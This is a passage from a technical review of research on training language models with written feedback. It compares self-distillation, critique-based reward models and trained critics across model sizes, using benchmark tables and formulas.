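The original paper's science and tool-use experiments did include held-out questions, and SDPO averaged 70.2% in them while GRPO averaged 66.6%. The feedback in those experiments was a correct answer that the model itself had produced. Adhinarta and colleagues found that the two methods did about equally well on new questions in the subject the model had trained on, but differed outside it. For example, training Qwen3-8B on chemistry with SDPO lowered its average on biology, physics, materials science and tool use by 16.6 points,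 while training it with GRPO raised that average by 1.6. In chemistry itself, SDPO scored higher in this case, with 77.7% to GRPO's 68.9%.

Given these results, SDPO's growing lead between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters may show that larger models learn solutions to particular problems faster from feedback, but it is not evidence that they become better programmers. The predictive law could have the same weakness if He and colleagues, who followed the SDPO method, also tested on training problems.

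### What happens above 8 billion parameters?

On new problems, SDPO trailed GRPO by 6.2 points at 8 billion parameters and by 5.4 points at 14 billion. This narrowing is too small to suggest that SDPO will catch up with GRPO in larger models.

*SRPO* (2026) trains a model with the help of its own written reflections on its attempts. SRPO's lead over GRPO shrank as the model grew, from 7.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 5.3 at 8 billion and 3.8 at 32 billion. These are absolute gains, so part of the decline could be because larger models had less room to improve. But a larger model also gains less from writing down what it can already work out, as in *Constitutional AI*.

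*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found no benefit from feedback in a 120-billion-parameter model writing code for graphics chips. The model scored 26.3% after SDPO with feedback from running its code, and 30.4% when the self-teacher saw only the original prompt. The score with feedback was lower in all three runs. The paper suggests that error messages may add little to what such a large model has already learned. It also notes that the task supplied detailed numerical rewards, which could make the text redundant, and that harder tasks might give a different result. The experiment tested only one model on one set of tasks, so it can't separate these explanations.

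Two other studies found that benefits grew with model size, but neither tested models above 8 billion parameters. *DualOPSD* (2026) gives the self-teacher information that the learner doesn't have. It reports average gains across three benchmarks of 1.5 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 12.3 at 4 billion and 15.7 at 8 billion. In *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026), a different form of self-distillation raised the average score on six mathematics tests, as the table below shows. The table's last column is calculated from the first and third.

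| Qwen3 learner | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation | Errors removed by self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.5 | 33.8 | 37.7 | 19% |
| 4 billion | 31.9 | 45.8 | 49.5 | 26% |
| 8 billion | 33.0 | 46.5 | 52.5 | 29% |

Both the absolute gain and the share of errors removed rose with model size. The lead over GRPO was less regular, at 3.9, 3.7 and 6.0 points. Each method was trained only once at each size.

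The source of the feedback may explain some of the disagreement. The benefit shrank with model size in SRPO, where the model wrote its own reflections, but grew in SDPO and DualOPSD, where the self-teacher had information the learner lacked. This pattern fits the comparison of the 2022 experiments. The 120-billion-parameter result is an exception, unless the feedback there contained nothing new to the model.

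Another possibility is that some self-distillation gains have little to do with the feedback. Qwen3 models can answer directly or use a "thinking mode", in which they reason at length first. In some experiments, the self-teacher uses thinking mode and the learner doesn't. Adhinarta and colleagues studied one such method for mathematics, in which the self-teacher also sees a reference solution. Removing the solution barely changed the self-teacher's predictions. Passing on the habits of thinking mode affected the results much more than passing on the solution did.

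*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion from mathematics and programming experiments on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Self-distillation improved reasoning only under narrow conditions, which depended partly on whether the learner and self-teacher reasoned in compatible ways. Otherwise, answers became longer without improving, or performance declined. A larger gain at a larger size could therefore mean that the larger model has better reasoning habits to pass on. To rule this out, an experiment needs a self-teacher that sees no feedback.

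### Do written critiques work better?

In their February 2026 work on text feedback, Song and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon used a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to critique answers from a learner, Llama-3.1-8B. The learner wrote an answer, received a written critique and tried again.

In their first method, the learner trains on its second answers as if it had written them straight away. Each second answer $y_1$ gets the advantage

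$$A = R(y_1) - \text{average reward of the first answers}.$$

The choice of average affects how much the learner can learn from critiques. Suppose two of eight first answers are right and, after critiques, all eight second answers are right. Ordinary GRPO would compare each second answer with the average of the second answers, giving them all an advantage of zero. Comparing them with the first answers' average of 0.25 instead gives each an advantage of 0.75, so the learner keeps learning from good critiques until its first answers are just as good.

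The second method trains the learner to predict the critique as well as to earn rewards. This can help even when every answer fails, because the learner can still learn from the critique of each failure. If only one answer in a thousand is right, a learner that depends on rewards alone needs about a thousand attempts to see one success.

The table shows the percentage of first answers that were correct. In Knights and Knaves puzzles, the solver must work out which speakers always lie. "GRPO with critiques" rewards both answers but has no special method for carrying the correction over to the first answer.

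| Task | Before | GRPO | GRPO with critiques | Training on second answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path puzzles | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

On most tasks, just showing the learner critiques during training did little to improve its first answers. The two new methods more than doubled GRPO's accuracy on Knights and Knaves and Shortest Path, and both beat GRPO on creative writing. The gains were much smaller on MATH500, where the training problems came from a different collection. Predicting critiques removed 31% of the errors there, compared with 24% for GRPO.

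The content of the critiques mattered too. Training on second answers worked less well when the team replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the learner's answer was correct. But the critic had about thirty times as many parameters as the learner, so it could probably solve many problems that the learner couldn't. Its critiques may have passed on some of this ability, and the benefit might be smaller with a critic of the learner's own size.

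Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, tested what a critique should contain. Their learner, Qwen3-1.7B, divided its solutions to math problems into numbered steps. A 32-billion-parameter critic, given these steps and a reference solution, copied the correct steps word for word and replaced the wrong ones, staying as close as possible to the learner's approach. The self-teacher used either this critique or a reference solution.

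Averaged over 12 answers per problem, accuracy reached 35.8% with the critiques, 30.6% with the reference solutions and 19.7% with GRPO. When the learner's most common answer to each problem counted as its final answer, accuracy was 56.7%, 43.3% and 26.7%, respectively.

Kara and Ersoy explain the difference using the token advantages. A reference solution may take another route or use different notation, so the self-teacher lowers the probability of almost every token in the learner's answer, even when that answer is correct. The matched critique lowers the probability of tokens near the mistake and supports the steps before it. When the critic wrote only "This step is correct" instead of copying the step, the advantages on correct steps became negative again. When the learner's attempt was so poor that the critic had to write a whole new solution, the critique had much the same effect as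 a reference solution.

The comparison used only 30 test problems, so the 5.3-point lead over reference solutions amounts to between one and two problems. The pair also reported each method's best result on those problems during training, which makes all the scores somewhat too high. The lead over GRPO is harder to interpret because the self-teacher used thinking mode and the learner did not. Given the findings of Adhinarta and colleagues, that difference alone could account for part of the lead. Thinking mode can't explain the lead over reference solutions, since the self-teacher used it in both cases.

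The learner had 1.7 billion parameters, a size at which models gained little from SDPO's error messages. Unlike an error message, a matched critique includes the correction. The size at which a learner begins to benefit may therefore depend on how much of the correction the feedback states. Neither Kara and Ersoy nor Song and colleagues varied the size of their learner, so it is unclear whether a larger one would gain more from the same critiques or would already avoid most of the mistakes.

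## Do written critiques make reward models more accurate?

An ordinary reward model scores an answer without first redoing a sum or tracing a bug. Since 2024, researchers have tried to improve reward models by adding a written critique before the score. In one design, a second model criticises each answer, and the reward model reads the answer and critique together before scoring. In the other, the reward model writes the critique itself, then scores the answer with that critique as part of its input. Both kinds of reward model still learn from preference feedback, so a fair test compares them with an ordinary reward model trained on the same preferences.

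### Critiques from another model

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) tested the first design on 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with one human annotator choosing the better answer in each pair. A critic wrote a short paragraph about each answer without seeing the other one. The critic is also needed at test time, because the reward model was trained with critiques as part of its input.

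They measured accuracy on RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2), which has 2,985 pairs in four categories. The "Hard chat" category contains trick questions and bad answers that look good. The table shows accuracy without critiques and then with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo. The averages are over the four categories.

| Starting model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
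| Llama 2 base, 7 billion | 20.1 → 24.5 | 64.3 → 70.0 | 60.0 → 62.7 | 54.5 → 75.0 | 49.7 → 58.0 |
| Command base, 35 billion | 24.9 → 38.3 | 69.3 → 79.6 | 60.0 → 68.8 | 71.8 → 85.3 | 56.5 → 68.0 |
| Command R, 35 billion | 38.6 → 38.0 | 73.9 → 82.5 | 75.1 → 74.1 | 90.3 → 87.1 | 69.5 → 70.4 |

The chat scores are far below chance, so training on 5,000 pairs had taught these reward models to prefer the worse response more often than not in ordinary conversation. With more pairs, chat accuracy rose to about 91%, which left little room for critiques to improve it. On hard chat, critiques helped at every amount of data. On reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo's critiques removed 45% of the smaller base model's errors and 48% of the larger one's.

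It is unclear from this study whether larger reward models gain more from critiques. Critiques added 8.3 points to the 7-billion-parameter model and 11.5 to the 35-billion-parameter base model when the four categories are weighted equally, but about 12 points to each when every question is weighted equally. The paper reports gains of 16 and 14 points, which don't match its category scores.

Earlier training mattered, though. Command R has as many parameters as the Command base model, but Cohere, which makes both, had already trained it on a large amount of preference data. GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised Command R's average score by less than a point, and those from every other critic lowered it.

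Bad critiques can also make reward models less accurate. When Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the critiques, the smallest reward model's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 43.1% on reasoning and from 60.0% to 38.8% on safety. Larger critics generally helped more. In an early experiment, a small set of human critiques did slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's.

Ye and colleagues estimate that one preference pair with good critiques can be worth 40 pairs without them. In their comparison, 5,000 pairs with critiques by GPT-4 Turbo produced a better reward model than 200,000 pairs without critiques. With critiques by Command R+, a 103-billion-parameter model, 5,000 pairs were worth about 90,000 pairs without critiques, or 18 each. When both sets had 200,000 pairs, Command R+'s critiques made little difference overall. These ratios count only the human labels saved, not the cost of running the critic on every answer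 the reward model scores.

### A reward model that writes its own critique

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, tried the second design with Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Training has three steps:

1. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, writes a critique of every answer in the preference data. Fine-tuning teaches the smaller model to write similar ones.
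2. The fine-tuned model criticises the same answers, and its critiques replace those of the larger model.
3. The developers add a layer that outputs a score, and train the whole model on the critiques from step 2.

With $c_w$ and $c_l$ as the critiques of the winning and losing answers, the loss in step 3 is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, c_w) - r(x, y_l, c_l)\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}.$$

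The first term is the usual reward-model loss, except that each score also depends on a critique. The second is the ordinary next-word loss on the critiques, which keeps the model able to write them.

On RewardBench, a reward model with written critiques was 4.65 points more accurate than an ordinary one at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 points more accurate at 70 billion. Judging from the plotted averages, critiques removed about a sixth of the smaller model's errors and a quarter of the larger one's. On this benchmark, critiques therefore improved accuracy somewhat more at the larger size.

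In a second test, critiques helped the small reward model more than the large one, the opposite of the first test. An 8-billion-parameter learner wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. Giving the reward model critiques raised the learner's win rate against a 70-billion-parameter model by 1.84 points when the reward model was small and by 0.89 points when it was large. With only two reward model sizes and gains this small, neither trend is well established.

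Step 2 was essential. When the team instead trained the scoring layer on the 405-billion-parameter model's critiques, accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8 billion parameters, more than the whole gain, and by 3.03 points at 70 billion. The scoring layer had learned to rely on better critiques than it would receive in use.

One of the paper's examples shows that a model's score can contradict its critique. The question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, which is −2. A wrong answer gives −1 because of a sign error. The 8-billion-parameter model's critique describes −1 as "the only valid solution", yet the model scores this answer below the correct one.

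### Is the gain copied from a stronger critic?

In Critique-out-Loud, the 405-billion-parameter model both chose the winning answers and wrote the first critiques. The ordinary reward models were trained on its choices but not its critiques, so the gain from adding critiques could come from knowledge copied from a stronger model.

Ye and colleagues tested this objection by asking Command R+ to score the answers directly. It was right on only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs, while a 35-billion-parameter reward model reading Command R+'s critiques was right on 81.4%. But many of Command R+'s failures were ties, in which it gave both answers the same mark out of ten. If all the failures were ties, breaking them at random would have raised its accuracy to about 53%. This control greatly understates the critic's ability to judge, so it can't rule out copying.

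In the same results, adding critiques from Command R, a further-trained version of the Command base model, raised the base model's average from 56.5% to 59.2%. Starting from Command R itself, without critiques, gave 69.5%. The critiques produced only about a fifth of the improvement that came from starting with Command R.

The best answer to the objection is an experiment with no stronger critic. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Critic-RM, which Meta first released in November 2024. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes ten critiques of each answer, each ending in a mark from 1 to 10. The team discards a pair if the answer labeled as preferred does not get the higher average mark. The same model then rates the remaining critiques, and the team trains on the best two for each answer. In a variant, the model merges several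 critiques into a summary. Training focuses first on writing critiques and then shifts to scoring, because reward models tend to overfit when trained repeatedly on the same preferences.

Yu and colleagues also rebuilt the two earlier designs with the same 70-billion-parameter model and the same preferences:

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
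| No critiques | 98.3 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 86.4 |
| Critiques added to answers | 97.6 | 76.8 | 88.5 | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 98.0 | 75.6 | 87.6 | 89.0 | 87.6 |
| Critic-RM | 97.5 | 79.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 90.5 |

Critic-RM removed about 30% of the ordinary reward model's errors without help from a stronger model, so copying one can't be the whole explanation. Without filtering, results were poor, especially on hard chat. But filtering also discards pairs whose labels don't match the model's judgments, so some of the gain may come from cleaner preference data.

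Most of the improvement is in safety, which rose by 10.3 points, while reasoning rose by 2.6. Critique-out-Loud gained only 1.2 points overall, compared with 5.84 in its own paper. The starting model probably explains much of the difference. Ankner and colleagues started with a base model, while Meta's team started with one that had already been post-trained, as Command R had been.

### Can extra computation replace a larger model?

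When a reward model writes critiques, developers can sample several for the same answer and average the resulting scores. An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same score every time, but a new critique may catch something the last one missed. In Critique-out-Loud, averaging over up to 16 critiques improved accuracy only on reasoning, by 0.70 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.49 at 70 billion. The smaller model improved steadily only on problems with solutions of one or two sentences. For Critic-RM, using 32 critiques raised accuracy by half a point overall.

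Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, designed a reward model, DeepSeek-GRM, to benefit more from repetition. It has no scoring layer. It writes down principles for judging the question at hand, criticises the answers by those principles, and ends with a mark from 1 to 10 for each. Reinforcement learning gives it a reward of 1 if the best answer gets the highest mark and −1 otherwise. To judge $k$ times, developers add up the marks:

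$$S_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}.$$

Summing 32 marks also allows much finer distinctions than a single mark out of ten. A separate reward model can improve the result by discarding the half of the critiques that look least reliable.

On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% with one judgment and 88.5% with 32. A version with 671 billion parameters scored 88.4% with one. These scores don't by themselves show that extra judgments can substitute for size, because the larger model had not been through reinforcement learning, which the team lacked the resources to run above 27 billion parameters. Before reinforcement learning, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 85.3% with eight judgments, the same as a 236-billion-parameter version and about three points below the largest.

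The exchange also fails on some tasks. The next table compares DeepSeek-GRM with an ordinary reward model of the same size, trained on compatible data from the same collection. The last column shows results from 32 critiques with the unreliable half discarded.

| Test | No critiques | One critique | 32 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced preferences | 68.3 | 64.7 | 67.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 73.2 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
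| Programming | 68.8 | 50.1 | 50.8 |
| Precise instructions | 66.0 | 59.8 | 70.4 |
| Helpfulness | 83.0 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Harmlessness | 51.0 | 76.1 | 77.4 |

On programming, DeepSeek-GRM did no better than chance, whether it sampled one critique or 32. Given a correct reference answer, it judged 86.6% of the programming pairs correctly, so it could compare a program with a known solution but could not tell which program was right without one. Sampling more critiques didn't help because it only removes errors that vary from one critique to the next.

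The large advantage on harmlessness agrees with Critic-RM's gains on safety. Outside that area, a single critique mostly made judgments worse. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 across all the tests, compared with 68.6 for the ordinary reward model. This lead is doubtful because the paper's RewardBench totals for two models without critiques don't match their category scores and appear to be swapped. Recalculating the total raises the ordinary model's average to 70.0. With thirty-two filtered critiques, DeepSeek-GRM averages 72.8 but uses much more computation per answer.

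A long chain of reasoning may work better than many short critiques when an answer has to be checked step by step. On a 300-question sample of RewardBench, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, scored 95.6% on reasoning but only 73.3% on safety. The DeepSeek-GRM of the same size scored 86.6% on reasoning and 88.3% on safety, though on the full test. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that longer thinking before the verdict raised RewardBench accuracy for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

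Reward models trained to reason at length did well on the subjects where DeepSeek-GRM was weak. In *RM-R1* (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model scored 91.8% on mathematics and 74.1% on code on the RM-Bench test, where the previous best scores were 73% and 63%. A 14-billion-parameter version beat ordinary reward models of 70 and 340 billion parameters on average. But it started from a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the objection about copying applies here too.

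Small reward models may not reason well enough to benefit from writing critiques. *Think Twice* (2025) found that reasoning reward models with more than 14 billion parameters beat other kinds of reward models, while one with 7 billion did worse than even weak reward models that don't reason. These models differ in training data as well as size, so 14 billion is not a fixed threshold.

Better preference data has since erased much of the lead that critique-writing reward models had over larger ordinary ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists RM-Bench scores of 81.6% and 82.6% for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, which score responses without writing critiques and were trained on 26 million preference pairs. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.1% for a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 model, which writes out its reasoning. Reasoning can still help a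 model that keeps its scoring layer. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) trains the reasoning so that the scoring layer's predictions better fit the preference labels, and the resulting model beat a reward model that only writes.

### Right verdicts with wrong critiques

The reciprocal problem illustrates a weakness of reinforcement learning on verdicts. A reward model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and when it is right, training reinforces whatever critique came before the guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* therefore also rewards critiques for resembling human ones. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies a reward for sound reasoning by a reward for the right verdict, so a lucky guess with bad reasons gets little reward. Both parts are necessary because a model with no reward for the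 verdict can reach conclusions that contradict its own reasoning.

Human critiques are expensive, so Li and colleagues looked for a way to make a few of them go further. Of their 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 had human critiques. An outside model turned each human critique into a list of key points, and a helper model learned to write such lists for pairs that had no critique. A second helper compares the reward model's critique with the list and counts the points it covers correctly ($m$), leaves out ($u$) or gets wrong ($e$). The quality of the critique is

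$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

A critique with three points right, one missing and one wrong scores 0.67. The reward model gets credit for $q$ only when its verdict is also correct. After training, it works without the helpers.

Compared with reinforcement learning on verdicts alone, this raised average accuracy across seven tests from 65.9% to 69.2% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 67.4% to 70.3% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Each model made 9–10% fewer errors. Simply imitating the human critiques lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by 1.5 points from its untrained level and raised the Gemma model's by 2.1. The two models belong to different families, so size may not explain the difference between them.

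The critiques also improved. When the Gemma model got no credit for critique quality, 26% of its correct verdicts came with a critique that missed at least half of the main arguments in the human critique, compared with 17% when it did get credit. Results improved with the first 3,000 human critiques and kept improving up to 12,000, with the same preference pairs throughout.

The benefit of critiques carried over when Li and colleagues used each version of the Gemma reward model to train a 4-billion-parameter model. On Arena Hard, that model's score rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the reward model trained only on verdicts, and to 21.4 with the one also trained on human critiques. On a test of following precise instructions, the first reward model lowered the score by 1.1 points and the second raised it by 2.2.

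## When do critiques help in reasoning and coding?

In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can score a learner's refinements, which makes it possible to measure how much a critique helped.

In *CriticEval*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked language models to correct flawed answers from a range of other models. The model making the correction saw either a critique prepared by human annotators, a critique it had written itself, or no critique. For mathematics and programming, the score was the percentage of corrections that were right. For five other tasks (translation, chat, question answering, summaries and avoiding harm), GPT-4 marked the corrections out of 10.

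| Critique the learner saw | Mathematics and programming | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human-annotated | 43.66% | 7.12 |
| Its own | 13.01% | 5.48 |
| None | 14.44% | 5.16 |

In mathematics and programming, human-annotated critiques tripled the success rate, while the models' own critiques slightly lowered it. On the other tasks, the models' own critiques helped a little and human-annotated ones helped much more. The models' critiques were also worse in mathematics and programming, where GPT-4 rated them 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 4.9 on the other tasks. On this scale, a human-annotated critique counts as 8.

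GPT-4 drafted the critiques, with access to the correct answers for mathematics and programming. Annotators then checked the drafts, revised about a quarter of them, and removed direct references to the correct answer. With the help of these critiques, GPT-4 corrected only 50% of the written mathematics solutions, so they probably didn't often contain an answer it could copy. But a critic with the correct answer can identify the exact step that went wrong, which an ordinary reviewer might not find. The 43.66% therefore reflects the benefit of accurate critiques, and typical human critiques may help less.

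Larger learners did better with the same human-annotated critiques. Qwen models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters corrected 32%, 38% and 55% of the answers. Some of this difference may come from problem-solving ability, since a larger model would also correct more answers without a critique. Critique quality mattered more than the critic's size. A 20-billion-parameter learner corrected 50.5% of answers with human-annotated critiques, 10.3% with its own, and 7.2% with critiques from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

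### Why do models fail to correct their own reasoning?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again. They compared this with a version from earlier research, in which the experimenter checks each answer against the answer key and asks for a revision only if the answer is wrong. The table gives accuracy after up to two rounds.

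| Model and test | First answer | Revised without the key | Revised with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Without the answer key, every model became less accurate. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to correct a mistake. The common-sense test is multiple choice with plausible wrong options, and asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems often pushed it towards one of them. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct.

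A little arithmetic shows why this matters more for strong learners. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, describe revision by how often it fixes wrong answers and how often it preserves right ones. Let $a$ be the accuracy before revision, $f$ the fraction of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $b$ the fraction of right answers that it breaks. The new accuracy is

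$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f,$$

which is an improvement only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Suppose a critic's advice leads the learner to fix a fraction $f = 30\%$ of its wrong answers and break a fraction $b = 5\%$ of its right ones. A learner that starts at 40% accuracy rises to 56%, but one that starts at 90% falls to 88.5%. If the rates stay the same, repeated revision takes both learners towards $f/(f+b)$, or about 86%. To improve a learner that is already at 90%, $f$ would have to be more than nine times $b$.

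The rates won't stay exactly the same as the learner improves. Its remaining errors are harder to find, which lowers $f$, but it may also be better at ignoring bad advice, which would lower $b$. GPT-4 kept its first answers more often than GPT-3.5 did. An answer key makes $b$ zero, so accuracy can't fall even if the critiques are poor.

A fair test of critique also has to count the extra computation. Huang and colleagues had several copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's solutions to school mathematics problems. With nine answers per problem, this method reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. A single answer scored 76.7%, so the improvement seems to have come from having more attempts rather than from the criticism.

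These models are from 2023, and newer reasoning models often correct themselves while working towards an answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models often recovered, even those with no training in long reasoning. They suggest that training in long reasoning strengthens an ability the models already had. But a planted error may be easier for a model to notice than its own, since it might never have made the planted one. Lu and colleagues found that reasoning training made Qwen models more likely to accept their own wrong answers, which also suggests that a model's own errors may be harder for it to catch.

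Training on critiques can also make a separate round of revision useful. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports this for a reasoning model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. After the model was trained on critiques it had written itself, revision raised its accuracy from 23.3% to 33.3%, correcting four wrong answers and making one correct answer wrong. After it was trained on critiques by DeepSeek-R1, revision raised its accuracy from 23.3% to 40.0%, correcting six wrong answers and again making one correct answer wrong.

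This is the opposite of the 2023 result, but the model started with only seven right answers, so it had few to lose. Using its own critiques, it changed one of those seven to a wrong answer and corrected four of the 23 wrong ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 60% accuracy would end up slightly worse. One lost answer isn't enough to estimate a rate, so the result shows that a reasoning model can correct itself but leaves open whether revision would help a much more accurate one.

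### What does running the program add?

Running a program produces information that neither the learner nor the critic had before. Xie and colleagues, at the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, tested how much this information helps on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The learner was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. The table shows the percentage of all problems it solved, and the percentages it fixed and broke by revising.

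| What the learner saw before revising | Solved | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 7.88 | – | – |
| Its own critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Its own critique, written after reading the test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| A trained critic's critique, without test results | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

Raw test results added only 1.1 points, and a critique without them added 0.5. Together they added 3.9 points, more than twice the sum of the separate gains. Test results alone don't explain how to fix a program, but the model could work out some of that in its critique. With both, it also no longer broke any working programs.

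The trained critic did equally well without running anything. Xie and colleagues started from the same Qwen model and trained it in two stages:

1. The model writes critiques with hints from test results. If a program fails only some tests, the hint includes the exact error. If it fails completely, the hint is to start again. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to write these critiques without the hints.
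2. The critic writes several critiques of the same program, and the learner revises the program once for each. A critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests, and 0 otherwise. GRPO makes the critiques with above-average rewards more likely.

Nobody has to judge the critiques themselves. The first stage alone did no better than ordinary self-critique, because the critic led the learner to break almost as many programs as it fixed. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning cutting the share of broken programs from 3.03% to 0.85%, while the share of fixed programs rose from 3.52% to 4.73%.

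The same idea can work without tests if something else scores the revisions. In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had four small models revise each answer eight times per critique. They kept a pair of critiques for training only if the one labelled better also led to better revisions. Outside mathematics, a reward model scored the revisions, so its mistakes could affect the critic's training.

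### Does the trained critic help a stronger learner?

Xie and colleagues also gave their critic's feedback to GPT-4o, which solved far more CodeContests problems than the critic's starting model. One round of feedback raised GPT-4o's score from 20.6% to 23.0%, and five rounds raised it to 25.5%. Five rounds of GPT-4o's own critiques left its score unchanged. For the original Qwen learner, five rounds of the trained critic's feedback raised the score from 7.9% to 16.2%. GPT-4o therefore gained less than Qwen, both in percentage points and in the share of errors removed (6% versus 9%). Training may explain part of the difference, since the critic was trained only on Qwen's programs.

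The trained critic's advantage did not extend to every test. On recent LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-4o's score rose from 32.3% to 33.4% with the trained critic, but to 34.8% with its own critiques and 35.4% with those of the untrained Qwen model. On MBPP+, a set of basic programming exercises, both learners started at about 78% and no critic helped much. Five rounds of GPT-4o's critiques lowered the Qwen learner's score to 74.6%, because they broke 7.6% of the programs and fixed 4.3%. With the trained critic, its score was 78.7%.

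These comparisons don't show whether critiques were the best use of the computation. Five rounds require five critiques and five new programs, but the main results don't include a learner that writes the same number of programs from scratch and submits the most promising one.

Before training the critic, the team tried every pairing of learners and critics with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The critics could read the test results. The table shows how the number of CodeContests problems solved changed from the learner's first answers.

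| Learner | 7-billion critic | 14-billion critic | 32-billion critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | −33% | +22% | −11% |
| 14 billion | −9% | −9% | +9% |
| 32 billion | 0% | +30% | +50% |

The largest learner gained most, and critics smaller than their learner usually did harm or didn't help. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The percentages in the three rows are multiples of one ninth, one eleventh and one tenth, so the learners had probably solved only about 9, 11 and 10 problems to begin with, and the 11% loss in the first row could be a single problem.

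### Learning to write critiques instead of answers

A learner can also train on critiques and then answer new questions without a critic or a second attempt. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, collected 50,000 questions with unreliable answers, mostly in mathematics and science, and had GPT-4o critique each answer. They then trained the learner to produce the critique $c$ from the question $x$ and the answer $y$, by maximising $\log P(c \,|\, x, y)$. For comparison, they trained other copies of the learner to imitate either the original answers, only those GPT-4o had judged correct, or new answers written by GPT-4o.

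The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The last column is calculated from the first and third.

| Learner | Before training | Best result from imitating answers | Training on critiques | Errors removed by critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | 20.3 | 24.0 | 27.5 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 37.4 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 37.8 | 50.4 | 57.1 | 31% |

The benefit varies a lot even among models of the same size. The two Qwen models started at almost the same accuracy, but the one with more mathematics in its earlier training gained 19.3 points and the other gained 11.2. All three learners have 7 billion parameters, so these results cannot show how the benefit changes with size.

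GPT-4o was much stronger than the learners, so its critiques may have passed on some of its knowledge. That can't be the full explanation, because imitating GPT-4o's own answers raised Qwen2.5-Math only to 50.4%, while critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini raised it to 52.0%. Critiques are usually longer than answers, but a set of shorter ones still gave 55.2%. The method worked even though about 20% of the 50 GPT-4o critiques that the researchers checked by hand contained inaccuracies.

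Critique training also took little compute. With 8 GPU-hours of training, Qwen2.5-Math reached 50.2% on five of the tests, while a reinforcement learning project that started from the same model used 1,152 GPU-hours to reach 50.9%. The 8 GPU-hours don't include the compute GPT-4o used to write 50,000 critiques.

The models did not become good at correcting themselves, though. When Wang and colleagues had them critique and revise their own answers, the results were consistently worse than when they answered directly. The models missed errors and marked correct solutions as wrong, as in the 2023 experiments.

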